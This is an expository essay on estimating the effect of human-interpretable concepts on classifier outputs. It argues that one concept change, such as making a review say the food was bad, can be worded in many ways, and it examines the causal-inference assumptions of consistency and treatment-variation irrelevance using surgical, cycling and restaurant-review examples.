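# Concept effects on classifiers when one concept change can be written in many ways

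## Concept effects on a classifier and the many ways to write a concept change

A concept effect is the change in a classifier's output that results from changing one human-interpretable attribute, or concept, of its input. A classifier is a model that takes a text or an image and returns a score for each of several categories, such as positive and negative for a restaurant review. It computes those scores from a large number of learned parameters, and a person can learn very little from looking at the parameters about why a particular review was classified as positive. Researchers who want an explanation therefore often ask, in ordinary words, how far the score would have moved if the review had said that the food was bad and everything else had stayed the same.

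People deciding whether to trust a model need to know how much a concept affects its output. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) give the example of a hiring model in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. To judge whether the model is fair, one has to find out whether an applicant's gender affects its output more than the applicant's experience does.

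Comparing average scores won't settle such a question. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, imagine a set of photographs in which cars and bicycles usually appear together. Photographs with cars will then get higher bicycle scores than photographs without them, even if editing out the cars wouldn't change the classifier's output. They also trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images that each held a single red or green bar. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, recolouring the bars changed the classifier's output by 0.00 on average, but the difference between the average scores for the two colours was 0.21. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the classifier did come to depend on colour. Recolouring changed its output by 0.58, and the difference between the average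 scores was 1.00. Comparing average scores therefore overstated the effect of colour both times.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians have a notation for what would happen under each possible treatment. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, introduce it with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant on 1 January and dies within five days. The treatment $A$ is 1 for a transplant and 0 for none, and the outcome $Y$ is 1 for death and 0 for survival. Zeus has two potential outcomes: $Y^{a=1}$, his outcome with the transplant, and $Y^{a=0}$, his outcome without it. If he would have lived without the transplant, then $Y^{a=1}=1$ and $Y^{a=0}=0$. The difference between them is the causal effect of the transplant on Zeus.

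An average effect over many patients can be quite unlike the individual effects. Hernán and Robins use the example of Zeus's extended family of twenty people. Ten of them would die if everybody had the transplant, and ten would die if nobody did, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant changes the outcome for twelve of the twenty, killing six and saving six.

No real doctor can draw up such a table, because Zeus either has the transplant or doesn't. In *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, Imbens and Rubin follow Holland in calling this the "fundamental problem of causal inference": at most one potential outcome occurs for any one unit. A unit is whatever receives the treatment at a particular moment, so the same patient a year later is a different unit. They point out that a causal effect can be defined for a single unit, but learning about it typically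 takes many units, some treated and some not. Medical studies mostly report averages for this reason.

### From the patient to the review

Concept effects use the same scheme, with the starting input as the patient, the concept value as the treatment and the model's score as the outcome. The explained model, $f$, is the model whose output needs explaining, and $f(x)$ is its score on the input $x$. The concept value is the level an attribute takes. For example, food quality in a restaurant review can be positive, negative or not mentioned.

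| Causal inference | Heart transplant | Restaurant review |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Zeus | The starting review |
| Treatment | Transplant or no transplant | Food quality positive, negative or not mentioned |
| Outcome | Death or survival after five days | The score $f(x)$ |

Goyal and colleagues defined the population-level quantity and called it the causal concept effect, or CaCE. It is the average output of the classifier when one sets the concept to one value, minus the average output when one sets it to another:

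$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(X) \mid do(C=c')\right] - \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(X) \mid do(C=c)\right]$$

Here $C$ is the concept, $c$ and $c'$ are its old and new values, $X$ is an input, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The operator $do(C=c')$ means intervening to set the concept to $c'$, rather than selecting inputs that already have that value. If we drop the two $do$ operators and condition on the concept instead, the formula becomes the plain comparison that went wrong with the coloured bars.

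The small $g$ stands for the generative process, which turns a set of concept values into an actual image or text. Goyal and colleagues state that the effect depends on which process one chooses. They contrast the natural process behind street photographs with cars in them, which may be very complex, with a controlled process that pastes one fixed picture of a car onto an existing photograph. Both processes put a car in the image, but a classifier's score may not change by the same amount under each.

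The definition also assumes that one can set a single concept without changing the others, which may be impossible when two concepts exclude each other. *CausaLM* (2020) extended the definition from images to text classifiers and kept this assumption.

For a single input, the corresponding quantity is the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, which Abraham, D’Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, defined for their benchmark of restaurant reviews that people had edited one aspect at a time:

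$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(X) \mid do(C=c'),\, U=u\right] - f(x)$$

The new symbol $u$ is the situation that gave rise to the text. For a review, $u$ is one diner's evening at one restaurant, including everything about it that might have affected the writing. The first half of the formula is the average score over every text that could have been written about the same evening had the food been bad. The second half is a single score, because the original review already exists and has only one wording.

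Nobody can compute that average directly, so Abraham and colleagues put one edited text $x'$ in its place and take a subtraction:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_f(x, x') = f(x') - f(x)$$

Averaging these differences over a dataset gives an estimate of CaCE. For BERT, an early language model that they trained to predict star ratings from one to five, changing the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average. The same change raised it by 1.42 stars for service and 0.75 for noise. A concept-based explanation is supposed to provide estimates like these, and each is calculated from pairs of texts, using one particular wording for each text in a pair.

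In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) adopt both definitions for a newer benchmark in which a language model writes the texts. They run that model with its randomness switched off, so a given concept change in a given case yields exactly one new text. The average in the first half of ICaCE is then over one text, and the simple subtraction is exact for that model at that setting. They note that with the randomness switched on, the sampling of words would add noise.

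### A score for every text, but no rule for choosing the text

Unlike Zeus's doctors, someone studying a classifier can score the original review, edit it, and score the edited version without the first run affecting the second. Goyal and colleagues illustrate this in a causal diagram with thin arrows from the concepts to the image and a thick arrow from the image to the classifier's output. The thick arrow represents a mechanism the researcher has access to, since the researcher has $f$. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) makes the same point for text, where the counterfactual prediction is the trained classifier's output on the counterfactual text. (If $f$ is a language model that samples its answers, $f(x)$ means the expected score, which repeated runs can estimate to any desired precision.) Once the edited text is available, the fundamental problem of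 causal inference mostly goes away, because the researcher can observe both potential outcomes for one unit and doesn't need a population.

The difficulty arises one step earlier, at the thin arrows. Gat and colleagues observe that one cannot obtain a text's true counterfactual without the complete process that produced the text, so they approximate it, either by having a language model rewrite the review or by finding a similar review that already has the new concept value. They also find that averaging over several approximations improves every method they tested.

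But collecting more texts doesn't settle what counts as changing the concept. Ten people asked to make the food in a review negative will probably write ten different texts. Each may satisfy the request, and each has its own score. Many sentences can express the concept value "food quality: negative". A realization is any one text or image that expresses a given concept value for a given starting input. We can compute $f$ on every realization we write down, but we still need a rule for which realization, or which collection of them, "changing the concept" refers to. The $g$ in the formulas stands for such a rule but doesn't specify it.

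Medicine has the same gap, long known as multiple versions of treatment. Zeus might survive if Asclepios performed his heart transplant and die if Hygieia did. In that case, Hernán and Robins write, "the causal effect of heart transplant on Zeus's outcome" is not well defined until the surgeon is specified. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* treats donor livers as versions of treatment, since livers differ in quality and may lead to different survival, while going without a transplant has only one version. ICaCE similarly has one original review and many possible rewrites. Causal inference handles versions with two assumptions, consistency and treatment-variation irrelevance, which apply very differently to a classifier.

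Experimenters sometimes design a study so that a concept change can be made in only one way. In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues pasted an object, such as a dog, onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They used a single object and kept its size and position fixed, so "the object is present" had one realization per photograph. Changes to faces are harder to restrict in this way. Goyal and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for attributes such as eyeglasses, hair colour and smiling. They did not measure the effect of smiling, but someone who wanted to could edit a neutral face by lifting the corners of the mouth slightly or by giving it a broad grin with teeth and creased eyes. The label "smiling" covers both pictures, and a classifier could easily score them differently.

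### One review, four bad meals

To illustrate the rest of the argument with numbers, take the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," from a toy table that Abraham and colleagues use to introduce their benchmark. Suppose the explained model gives it a positive score of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task is to change food quality from positive to negative while leaving the decor and the waiter unchanged. The blunt wording below comes from the same table. The other three wordings and all of the scores, including the 0.60, are invented for illustration.

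| Realization | What the review now says about the food | Score $f(x')$ | Effect $f(x') - 0.60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "Terrible lobster" | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Mild | "The lobster was a letdown" | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Severe | "The lobster made us ill" | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| Sarcastic | "Excellent lobster, if you enjoy rubber" | 0.70 | +0.10 |

Most readers would agree that the food was bad in all four wordings. The scores contain no sampling error or confounding, because every row uses the same starting review, the same model and a single subtraction. Yet the severe wording has more than three times the effect of the mild one, and the sarcastic wording raises the score. A model that gives a lot of weight to words like "excellent" and "enjoy" and can't detect irony could well respond to sarcasm this way. The +0.10 would then be a true fact about the model that anyone relying on it would want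 to know.

A researcher who tried only the blunt edit would report that bad food lowers this review's score by 0.40. One who tried only the mild edit would report a minor effect, and one who tried only the sarcastic edit would conclude that bad food raises the score. All three would have followed the same instruction and done the arithmetic correctly, so it is unclear which of the four numbers is the effect of food quality.

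## The consistency assumption and treatment-variation irrelevance

Writing $Y^{a=1}$ for Zeus's outcome with a transplant assumes that there is exactly one such outcome. The statistician Donald Rubin pointed this out in 1980 and named the assumption the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). It combines two largely unrelated claims. "No interference" means that a person's outcome doesn't depend on which treatments other people receive. "No multiple versions of treatment" means that a treatment doesn't come in several forms that would give the same person different outcomes.

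Interference is a concern in medicine. Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2020), in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, discuss a programme that encourages mothers to breastfeed. One baby's weight doesn't normally depend on what another baby drinks, but in crowded conditions babies who go without breast milk may catch more infections and pass them on. A classifier rarely has this problem. If its parameters stay fixed and it scores reviews one at a time, the score of one review can't affect the score of the next. Pasting ten reviews into a single prompt for a language model could create interference, but that is easy to avoid.

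The trouble with concepts comes from "no multiple versions", which contains two assumptions, consistency and treatment-variation irrelevance. People often treat these as one, which is a mistake for a classifier because a suitable form of consistency is trivially true, while treatment-variation irrelevance is usually doubtful.

### Which surgeon?

In 2009, Cole and Frangakis, and separately VanderWeele, introduced notation that distinguishes a treatment from its version. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011) developed it at length in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*. They write $Y_j(a,k)$ for the outcome that person $j$ would have if treatment $a$ came in version $k$. In one of their examples, a hospital has three surgeons. Treatment $a=1$ is surgery, $a=0$ is no surgery, and $k$ identifies the surgeon who operates. Each patient then has three potential outcomes under surgery,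 $Y_j(1,1)$, $Y_j(1,2)$ and $Y_j(1,3)$, and only one without it.

Treatment-variation irrelevance is the assumption that the choice of surgeon makes no difference to the outcome:

$$Y_j(a,k) = Y_j(a,k') \quad \text{for every person } j \text{, treatment } a \text{, and versions } k, k'$$

Both sides of this equation are potential outcomes, so it involves no data and would be true or false even if the hospital never operated on anybody.

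Consistency connects a potential outcome with something that actually happened. Let $A_j$ be the treatment that person $j$ received and $Y_j$ the outcome that followed. If the surgeon makes no difference, we can drop $k$ and write $Y_j(a)$, and consistency is then

$$Y_j = Y_j(a) \quad \text{whenever } A_j = a$$

VanderWeele and Hernán also give a form that still makes sense when the surgeons differ. It includes the version $K_j$ that the patient received:

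$$Y_j = Y_j(a,k) \quad \text{whenever } A_j = a \text{ and } K_j = k$$

We call the equation that includes only the treatment *coarse consistency*, and the equation that also includes the surgeon *refined consistency*. Coarse consistency requires irrelevance, because without it $Y_j(a)$ isn't a single number. Rubin's "no multiple versions" assumption amounts to irrelevance and coarse consistency together.

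VanderWeele and Hernán note that irrelevance doesn't guarantee consistency. A golf example from Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, helps show why. The treatment is the club a golfer uses for the second shot on a short hole, a putter or an iron. The outcome is whether the golfer finishes the hole in two shots or fewer, and the ball's position after the first shot is the version of the treatment. Irrelevance would mean that a golfer who putts does equally well from every position, which is plainly false. Refined consistency would mean that a golfer who chose to putt from a given spot does as well as the same golfer would have done if made to putt from there. Knaeble and colleagues allow that a golfer may play differently when forced to use a certain club. Consistency would then fail even if the ball's position made no difference.

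### The same equations for a classifier

With the starting review $x$ in the patient's place and the new concept value $c'$ as the treatment, let $x'_k$ be the $k$-th realization of $c'$ for that review. The potential outcome is then

$$Y_x(c',k) = f(x'_k)$$

| Condition | Surgery | Restaurant review |
|---|---|---|
| Refined consistency | A patient of surgeon 2 has the outcome $Y_j(1,2)$ | Running $f$ on the text $x'_k$ returns $f(x'_k)$ |
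| Irrelevance | All three surgeons would give this patient the same outcome | $f$ gives the same score to every way of writing that the food was bad |
| Coarse consistency | A patient who had surgery has the outcome $Y_j(1)$ | A version of the review with bad food has "the" score for bad food |

Refined consistency holds for a classifier because the observed score and the potential score are the same function applied to the same text. The words "Terrible lobster" get the same score whether an angry diner wrote them or a researcher put them in place of something kinder. In medicine the assumption needs justification, because a patient who chose an operation may recover differently than if the same operation had been assigned.

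Consistency can still fail in a few ways, though careful bookkeeping can address them. The label $k$ has to identify the exact text. If "blunt wording" covers both "Terrible lobster" and "Awful lobster", the treatment has hidden versions again. If the explained model samples its answers, two runs on one text can disagree. Knaeble and colleagues define consistency for random outcomes as equality in distribution, meaning that the observed and potential outcomes have the same probabilities. Taking $f(x)$ to be an expected score has much the same effect. And if a company updates its model between two runs, the researcher has scored the two texts with different functions.

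Irrelevance is a substantive claim about $f$:

$$f(x'_k) = f(x'_{k'}) \quad \text{for all realizations } k, k' \text{ of } c'$$

The four ways of complaining about the lobster violate treatment-variation irrelevance because their scores range from 0.05 to 0.70. Two different scores would have been enough to show this. Trying examples can't establish irrelevance, because there are endless ways to write that food was bad. But a researcher can at least test it on a single review, which a hospital can't do with a single patient.

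Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran something close to such a test on the language model DeepSeek-R1, using 919 medical questions that each describe a patient. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they left the gender alone and had one sentence paraphrased. If wording were irrelevant, the second figure would have been zero apart from noise. That noise may not be negligible, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes change them even when the prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues checked for this on another set of medical prompts by sampling repeatedly from an unchanged prompt. A careless paraphrase can also alter the meaning, in which case it isn't another version of the same treatment. Wording alone may therefore account for less than the full 14.1%, but the result is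 still poor support for assuming irrelevance without checking.

Coarse consistency neither holds nor fails for the lobster review, because "the score it would have had if the food had been bad" doesn't specify a number to compare with an observed score.

VanderWeele and Hernán give the phrase a meaning even when the surgeons differ. Suppose that for each patient there is one surgeon, $K_j(1)$, whom the hospital would have assigned. They define $Y_j(1)$ as $Y_j(1, K_j(1))$, the patient's outcome under that surgeon, and coarse consistency holds again. But $Y_j(1)$ now depends on the hospital's rota, so a patient's potential outcome under surgery can change when the hospital reorganises its shifts, even if the patient and the surgeons stay the same. The equivalent for a review is the score of whichever wording this particular diner, hired editor or language model would have produced. That score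 is well defined, but it depends on the writer as well as on $f$.

### Irrelevant to what?

VanderWeele and Hernán also point out that versions of a treatment can be irrelevant for one outcome and relevant for another. Two surgeons' patients might survive at the same rate but have very different scars. For a concept effect, the outcome is the output of the model being explained, so versions that are irrelevant for one model may be relevant for another.

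Whether irrelevance holds depends on the classifier as well as on the texts and the concept. One classifier might first sort a review by food, decor and service, and then look up a fixed score for that combination. If the sorting stage recognises all four complaints about the lobster as complaints, they get the same score and irrelevance holds for them. A second classifier that adds up points for individual words would score them all differently. So nobody can certify a set of edited reviews as interchangeable for every classifier, and a benchmark whose edits were interchangeable for last year's model would need testing again on this year's.

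Even for a single model, whether treatment variation is irrelevant depends on which output is measured. If the explained model calls a review positive whenever its score is above 0.5, the blunt, mild and severe complaints all get the label "negative" and only the sarcastic one breaks irrelevance for the label, but all four get different scores. Yang and colleagues make a related point about flip rates, which count how often a model's answer changes. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 changes the model's output but not the flip rate. Finding that paraphrases never changed a model's score is therefore a stronger result than finding that they never changed its decision.

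### For every review, or only on average

Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, imagine a trial that assigns people to ride a bicycle 30 miles a week and records who loses five pounds. Unknown to the researcher, some ride on a hilly part of the bike path and others on a flat part. Some people would lose the weight only on the flat part, because they'd ride faster there, and others only on the hills, because they'd work harder. Schwartz and colleagues treat the existence of such people as a violation of Rubin's assumption.

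But the damage depends on whether one wants to know individual effects or the average effect. Suppose there are 100 riders, none of whom would lose the weight without riding. Thirty would lose it on either terrain, 20 only on the flat, 20 only on the hills, and 30 on neither. Fifty people lose the weight whether everybody rides on the flat or everybody rides on the hills. The average effect is therefore the same, even though the terrain changes the outcome for 40 of the riders.

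Irrelevance therefore comes in a strong form, which applies to every input, and a weak form, which applies only to the average over inputs $X$:

$$\text{strong:} \quad f(x'_k) = f(x'_{k'}) \text{ for every } x \qquad\qquad \text{weak:} \quad \mathbb{E}_X[f(X'_k)] = \mathbb{E}_X[f(X'_{k'})]$$

The weak form only makes sense if $k$ means the same kind of wording in every review, such as "blunt" or "mild". A second invented review, about soup, illustrates what the weak form allows if we assume that the effects of the two wordings on the model are swapped.

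| Starting review | Effect of the blunt wording | Effect of the mild wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lobster | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Soup | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| Average | −0.275 | −0.275 |

The estimate of CaCE, the average effect, is −0.275 with either wording, but the estimate of ICaCE for the lobster review is −0.40 or −0.15 depending on the wording. The weak form gives no basis for choosing between these two values.

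Even CaCE can vary with the choice of wording if that choice depends on the review. If each cyclist picks the terrain that suits them, 70 people lose the weight, but if each picks the wrong one, only 30 do. Similarly, using the blunt wording for the lobster review and the mild one for the soup review gives an average of −0.40, while doing the opposite gives −0.15. The weak form makes the choice of wording harmless only when every review gets the same wording or the wording is chosen at random, independently of the review. Human editors presumably choose words to suit the text, so their edits may well meet neither condition.

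### Averaging over readers

Political scientists who use texts as treatments need a similar assumption. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people read a candidate's biography and rate the candidate from 0 to 100. The researchers want to estimate the effect of military service, which a biography can mention in many ways. They can only randomize whole biographies, so they need a way to infer the effect of a feature that many texts share from the effects of whole texts.

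They use a codebook function for this, which reduces a text to the features of interest, for example 1 if the biography mentions military service and 0 if it doesn't. Write $h$ for that function, $T$ and $T'$ for two texts, and $Y_i(T)$ for the rating that reader $i$ would give after reading $T$. Egami and colleagues then rely on a condition from Fong and Grimmer called sufficiency. In effect, it requires that

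$$\text{if } h(T) = h(T'), \text{ then } \mathbb{E}_i[Y_i(T)] = \mathbb{E}_i[Y_i(T')]$$

The average runs over readers. One reader may prefer the first biography and another the second, as long as the differences cancel out. An earlier and stronger version of sufficiency required every single reader to respond identically to all texts with the same features. Egami and colleagues doubt that this often holds. Two biographies might both include the fact that the candidate served in the military, while one of them adds that the service ended in a dishonourable discharge. The codebook gives both a 1, and readers may well respond to them differently. (Averaging wouldn't rescue this particular case either, since most readers would presumably react in the same direction.)

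The weaker condition is at least plausible for human readers when the differences are matters of taste. But with a single classifier there is only one $i$, so the average of $Y_i(T)$ is just $f(T)$, and the condition becomes $f(T)=f(T')$, which is strong irrelevance.

Averaging over many starting reviews isn't a substitute. If $f$ overreacts to the word "letdown", it may do so in the same direction in every review where the word appears, so the errors wouldn't cancel. One could train the classifier twenty times from different random starting points and pool the results. That would describe the training procedure, but people who want an explanation usually want it for the particular copy making decisions about them.

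### An assumption or a theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl read the 2009 papers by Cole and Frangakis and by VanderWeele as turning consistency into an assumption that rules out side effects of the treatment, and he objected. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* (2010), he argues that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and holds even when different versions of a treatment have side effects on the outcome. He agrees that researchers need warnings about side effects, but he wants them in the causal model, as part of a graph or a set of equations that anyone can inspect.

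The theorem follows from how interventions are defined. A structural causal model has one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its causes. An intervention that sets $A$ to $a$ replaces the equation for $A$ with the constant $a$. If $A$ already had the value $a$ for this person, the replacement leaves every variable unchanged, so the potential outcome under $a$ is the outcome that occurred. The argument does not depend on how many versions of the treatment exist.

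For a review, the model has one equation for the text and one for the score. The text depends on the concept values, what happened to the diner that evening, and the diner's choice of words. The score is $f$ of the text. The original lobster review already describes good food, so if we set food quality to "positive" and keep the evening and the choice of words the same, we get the same text and the same score of 0.60. This review's potential outcome under good food is therefore 0.60, however erratic $f$ may be. ICaCE relies on this when it uses $f(x)$ as its second term.

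The theorem doesn't give a score for a review that says the food was bad, because the diner didn't write that review. To get that score, the researcher following Pearl has to write an equation for how the new words arise. It isn't obvious what that equation should be, or even what it would mean to keep the diner's choice of words while changing what the words are about.

VanderWeele and Hernán continued to call consistency an assumption. On their approach, "food quality: negative" has no potential outcome of its own until someone shows that the wordings are interchangeable, specifies one of them, or gives a rule for which one the review would have received. Schwartz and colleagues also report that Hernán and VanderWeele concluded from the exchange that versions of a treatment limit how far a causal effect carries over from one population to another. Similarly, a concept effect measured on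 edits by paid workers may not hold for complaints that customers write themselves.

*Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (Bynum, Perrett and colleagues, 2026) still lists the question as a matter of debate. Knaeble and colleagues build a method for cases where consistency fails, though they mention that some people treat it as an axiom. I expect the answer to matter little for classifiers, since both camps would accept the same four scores for the lobster review and neither could derive "the effect of bad food" from the concept label alone.

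### What stands inside the brackets

Many authors use "consistency" for both assumptions. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* gives the equation for coarse consistency, but its explanation describes treatment-variation irrelevance, the requirement that all realistic ways of delivering a treatment affect patients equally, whatever the equipment or the clinician. Goetghebeur and colleagues describe a looser kind of consistency, in which the mean outcome among people who had treatment $a$ equals the mean they would have had if somebody had set their treatment to $a$. This can hold without irrelevance, but they warn that the resulting effect applies only where the versions of the treatment occur in the same proportions as in the data.

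*Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026) states Rubin's condition as no variation in how the treatment is implemented. This is stricter than VanderWeele and Hernán's condition, which requires only that such variation not affect the outcome. Text can almost never meet the stricter condition, because practically any concept value can be worded in more than one way.

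In recent work on texts as treatments, the quickest way to see what a paper assumes is to look at the argument of $Y(\cdot)$. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026), it is the full treatment, such as the entire description of a university course. Consistency and "no hidden versions" apply to that whole object, much as refined consistency does, and the individual feature enters only later, through a comparison of policies that turn it on or off. Leavitt's *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) states SUTVA twice, once for the full configuration that a decision-maker encounters and once for the cue, which makes both levels explicit.

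Yang and colleagues make the same distinction for prompts. Swapping one gendered word for another is an unambiguous edit to the text and can be a well-defined treatment in its own right. But it is unclear how the edit changes the model's interpretation of the prompt, because the new word introduces other changes besides the intended one. They conclude that the variable's effect isn't uniquely defined when treatment-variation irrelevance fails.

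Other papers define the outcome as a function of the feature itself. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) writes $Y = Y(T)$, where $T$ is 1 if a linguistic feature is present and 0 if it is absent. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) assumes no hidden versions of an attribute that a reader perceives in the text. This is a much stronger assumption than assuming no hidden versions of a whole text, but the paper weakens it by treating the text's other relevant attributes as separate variables that also affect the outcome. Two texts then need to get the same response only if they match on those attributes as well. A classifier that gives credit for the word "excellent" in a sarcastic sentence would still violate the assumption, unless sarcasm or the word itself was among the attributes.

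## Which texts count as the same concept change

Treatment-variation irrelevance is a claim about all realizations of a concept value, so nobody can check it until somebody decides which texts are realizations. A hospital can list its surgeons, but no list exists of the ways to write that the food was bad. The researcher needs a membership rule instead, a procedure $h$ that looks at the starting review $x$ and a candidate text $x'$ and accepts or rejects the candidate as a way of giving $x$ the new concept value $c'$. The set of realizations is then

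$$\mathcal{R}_h(x,c') = \{x' : h \text{ accepts } x' \text{ for } x \text{ and } c'\}$$

A codebook, like those political scientists use to code the biographies of political candidates, can supply a rule for deciding which texts count as the same concept change. Researchers could code the original review and the proposed one for food, decor and service, and accept the proposed one if the food code has become negative and the other two codes haven't changed. Egami and colleagues stress that no codebook is correct for every purpose, because different questions call for different groupings of the same texts. Once the question is fixed, researchers can judge a codebook by its fidelity, meaning how little a text would surprise someone who had already read its label.

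### Wording, dose and accompanying concepts

Two candidate texts can differ in ways that look alike in a table of scores and mean quite different things.

| Difference | Example | Do both belong in the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Terrible lobster" and "Awful lobster" | Yes |
| Dose | "The lobster was a letdown" and "The lobster made us ill" | Only if the concept value covers both degrees |
| Accompanying concept | "Terrible lobster" and "Terrible lobster, and overpriced" | Only if the question lets price change too |

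If "terrible" and "awful" get different scores, this violates irrelevance, the assumption that different realizations of the same concept change have the same effect. A difference in scores between texts that change the concept by different amounts doesn't violate it, just as nobody expects 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug to work equally well. If mentioning the price changes the score, that is an effect of price. A researcher who counts all three differences as variation between realizations will make the model look more erratic than it is.

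Whether two texts differ in wording or in dose depends on the scale used for the concept. In the invented lobster example, the mild complaint changed the score by −0.15 and the severe one by −0.55. If food quality can only be positive, negative or not mentioned, these are two versions of one treatment with very different effects. On a five-point scale they would be two different treatments, and the same numbers would look sensible because worse food gets a lower score.

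A finer scale won't remove every problem of this sort. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) considers treatments that combine several components into an aggregate. Many combinations of component values give the same aggregate, and raising the aggregate by one unit may raise a particular component by more or less than one. The paper concludes that the effect of such a treatment isn't well defined, because treatment-variation irrelevance fails. Food quality is plausibly an aggregate too. A classifier could respond differently to cold lobster and tough lobster even if both deserve two out of five. The researcher can split the concept further or accept both complaints as versions of "two out of five".

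Membership can also be a matter of degree. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, a course description's formality score can represent the share of raters who would call it formal. This share measures agreement, which is easy to confuse with dose, or how strongly the text expresses the concept. All raters might agree that "a letdown" is a complaint and that it is a mild one.

### What the writer meant and what the reader noticed

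Sarcasm raises a different question, because "Excellent lobster, if you enjoy rubber" praises the food on its surface. Whether it expresses bad food depends on whose understanding counts. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) face this problem when they ask whether polite complaints get faster replies. They use a causal diagram that runs from the writer through the text to the reader:

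$$(T, Z) \;\to\; W \;\to\; (\tilde{T}, \tilde{Z}) \;\to\; Y$$

$T$ is the property the writer intends, such as politeness. $Z$ stands for everything else the writer conveys, such as topic and brevity, and it is usually correlated with $T$. Together they produce the words $W$. From those words the reader perceives a value of the property, $\tilde{T}$, along with other information, $\tilde{Z}$, and then produces the outcome $Y$, for example the time taken to reply. The diagram allows for two effects:

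$$\psi^{\text{writer}} = \mathbb{E}[Y; do(T=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y; do(T=0)]$$

$$\psi^{\text{reader}} = \mathbb{E}[Y; do(\tilde{T}=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y; do(\tilde{T}=0)]$$

The writer's effect corresponds to telling people to write politely, and the reader's effect to changing whether the reader takes the complaint as polite. Pryzant and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the two effects are equal and can be computed from existing texts and outcomes. First, the text has to account for any confounding between perception and outcome. Second, both values of $\tilde{T}$ have to be possible whatever else the reader perceives. Third, intent has to agree with perception, $T = \tilde{T}$, so that the reader's effect can stand in for the writer's.

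They consider agreement reasonable for Amazon reviews with one, two or five stars, since the reviewer chose the stars to communicate an opinion. Agreement is less safe to assume elsewhere. *TEXT-TRANSPORT* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) tests on EmoBank, a collection of sentences that distinguishes how positive the writer meant to be from how positive readers found the sentence.

Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, prefer a codebook that labels a text from the text alone. Intentions, they argue, can affect the outcome only by affecting what the text contains. And if a reader fails to notice the treatment, that changes how one should interpret the effect but leaves the label as it was. The simplest codebook of this kind is a list of words. Four invented examples show how far apart the criteria can be:

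| Text | The writer means that the food was bad | Most readers take it that way | A list of negative words catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible lobster" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Excellent lobster, if you enjoy rubber" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The lobster was certainly memorable" | Yes | No | No |
| "Wicked lobster" (as slang for very good) | No | Depends on the readers | Yes |

The first three texts count if the criterion is intention. If it is perception, the first two count and perhaps the last. Under the word list, only "Terrible lobster" and "Wicked lobster" count. The sarcastic wording, with its awkward effect of +0.10, therefore counts under intention and perception but not under the word list.

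In the diagram, the reader who perceives the property also produces the outcome. When a classifier $f$ produces the outcome, "perception" could mean what a person understands or what $f$ registers internally. If a researcher chose the second meaning and $f$ couldn't detect irony, the sarcastic review would not count as a complaint about the food, and the results would no longer show the model's mistake. The reader who decides membership therefore has to be someone other than $f$.

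### Aliasing

An attribute is aliased when another attribute that affects the outcome changes along with it. Fong and Grimmer's example is an experiment on whether appeals to ethnic or community identity get people to vote. One group read an ethnic appeal and the other a message about recycling. Only the ethnic appeal urged people to vote and reminded them when the election was, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of ethnicity.

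Fong and Grimmer also give an invented example in which making a campaign advertisement negative lowers turnout by 5 percentage points for one kind of advertisement and by 11 for another. The two kinds are equally common, so the true average effect is −8 points. But most of the negative advertisements are of the kind that goes with lower turnout anyway, and most of the others are of the kind that goes with higher turnout. Comparing average turnout after negative and other advertisements therefore gives −10.7 points, even though people were randomly assigned to advertisements. Fong and Grimmer also examined 51 articles from two leading political science journals that used texts as treatments, and their figures imply that 29 had designs in which aliasing was possible.

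Stating a patient's gender and using a gendered first name are a good test of which texts count as the same concept change for a classifier. "The patient is a woman" and "The patient, Emily, …" both convey gender, but a first name can also suggest age, ethnicity or social class. If those must be held fixed, swapping "Michael" for "Emily" is acceptable only when the two names match on them. Even the one-word gender swap that Yang and colleagues discuss shifts the statistics of the tokens (the words or pieces of words a language model reads) and the grammatical relations between words. These shifts don't disqualify the edit, because they are changes in wording rather than in any concept a person would name, but they are a reason to doubt that wording is irrelevant to the classifier's output.

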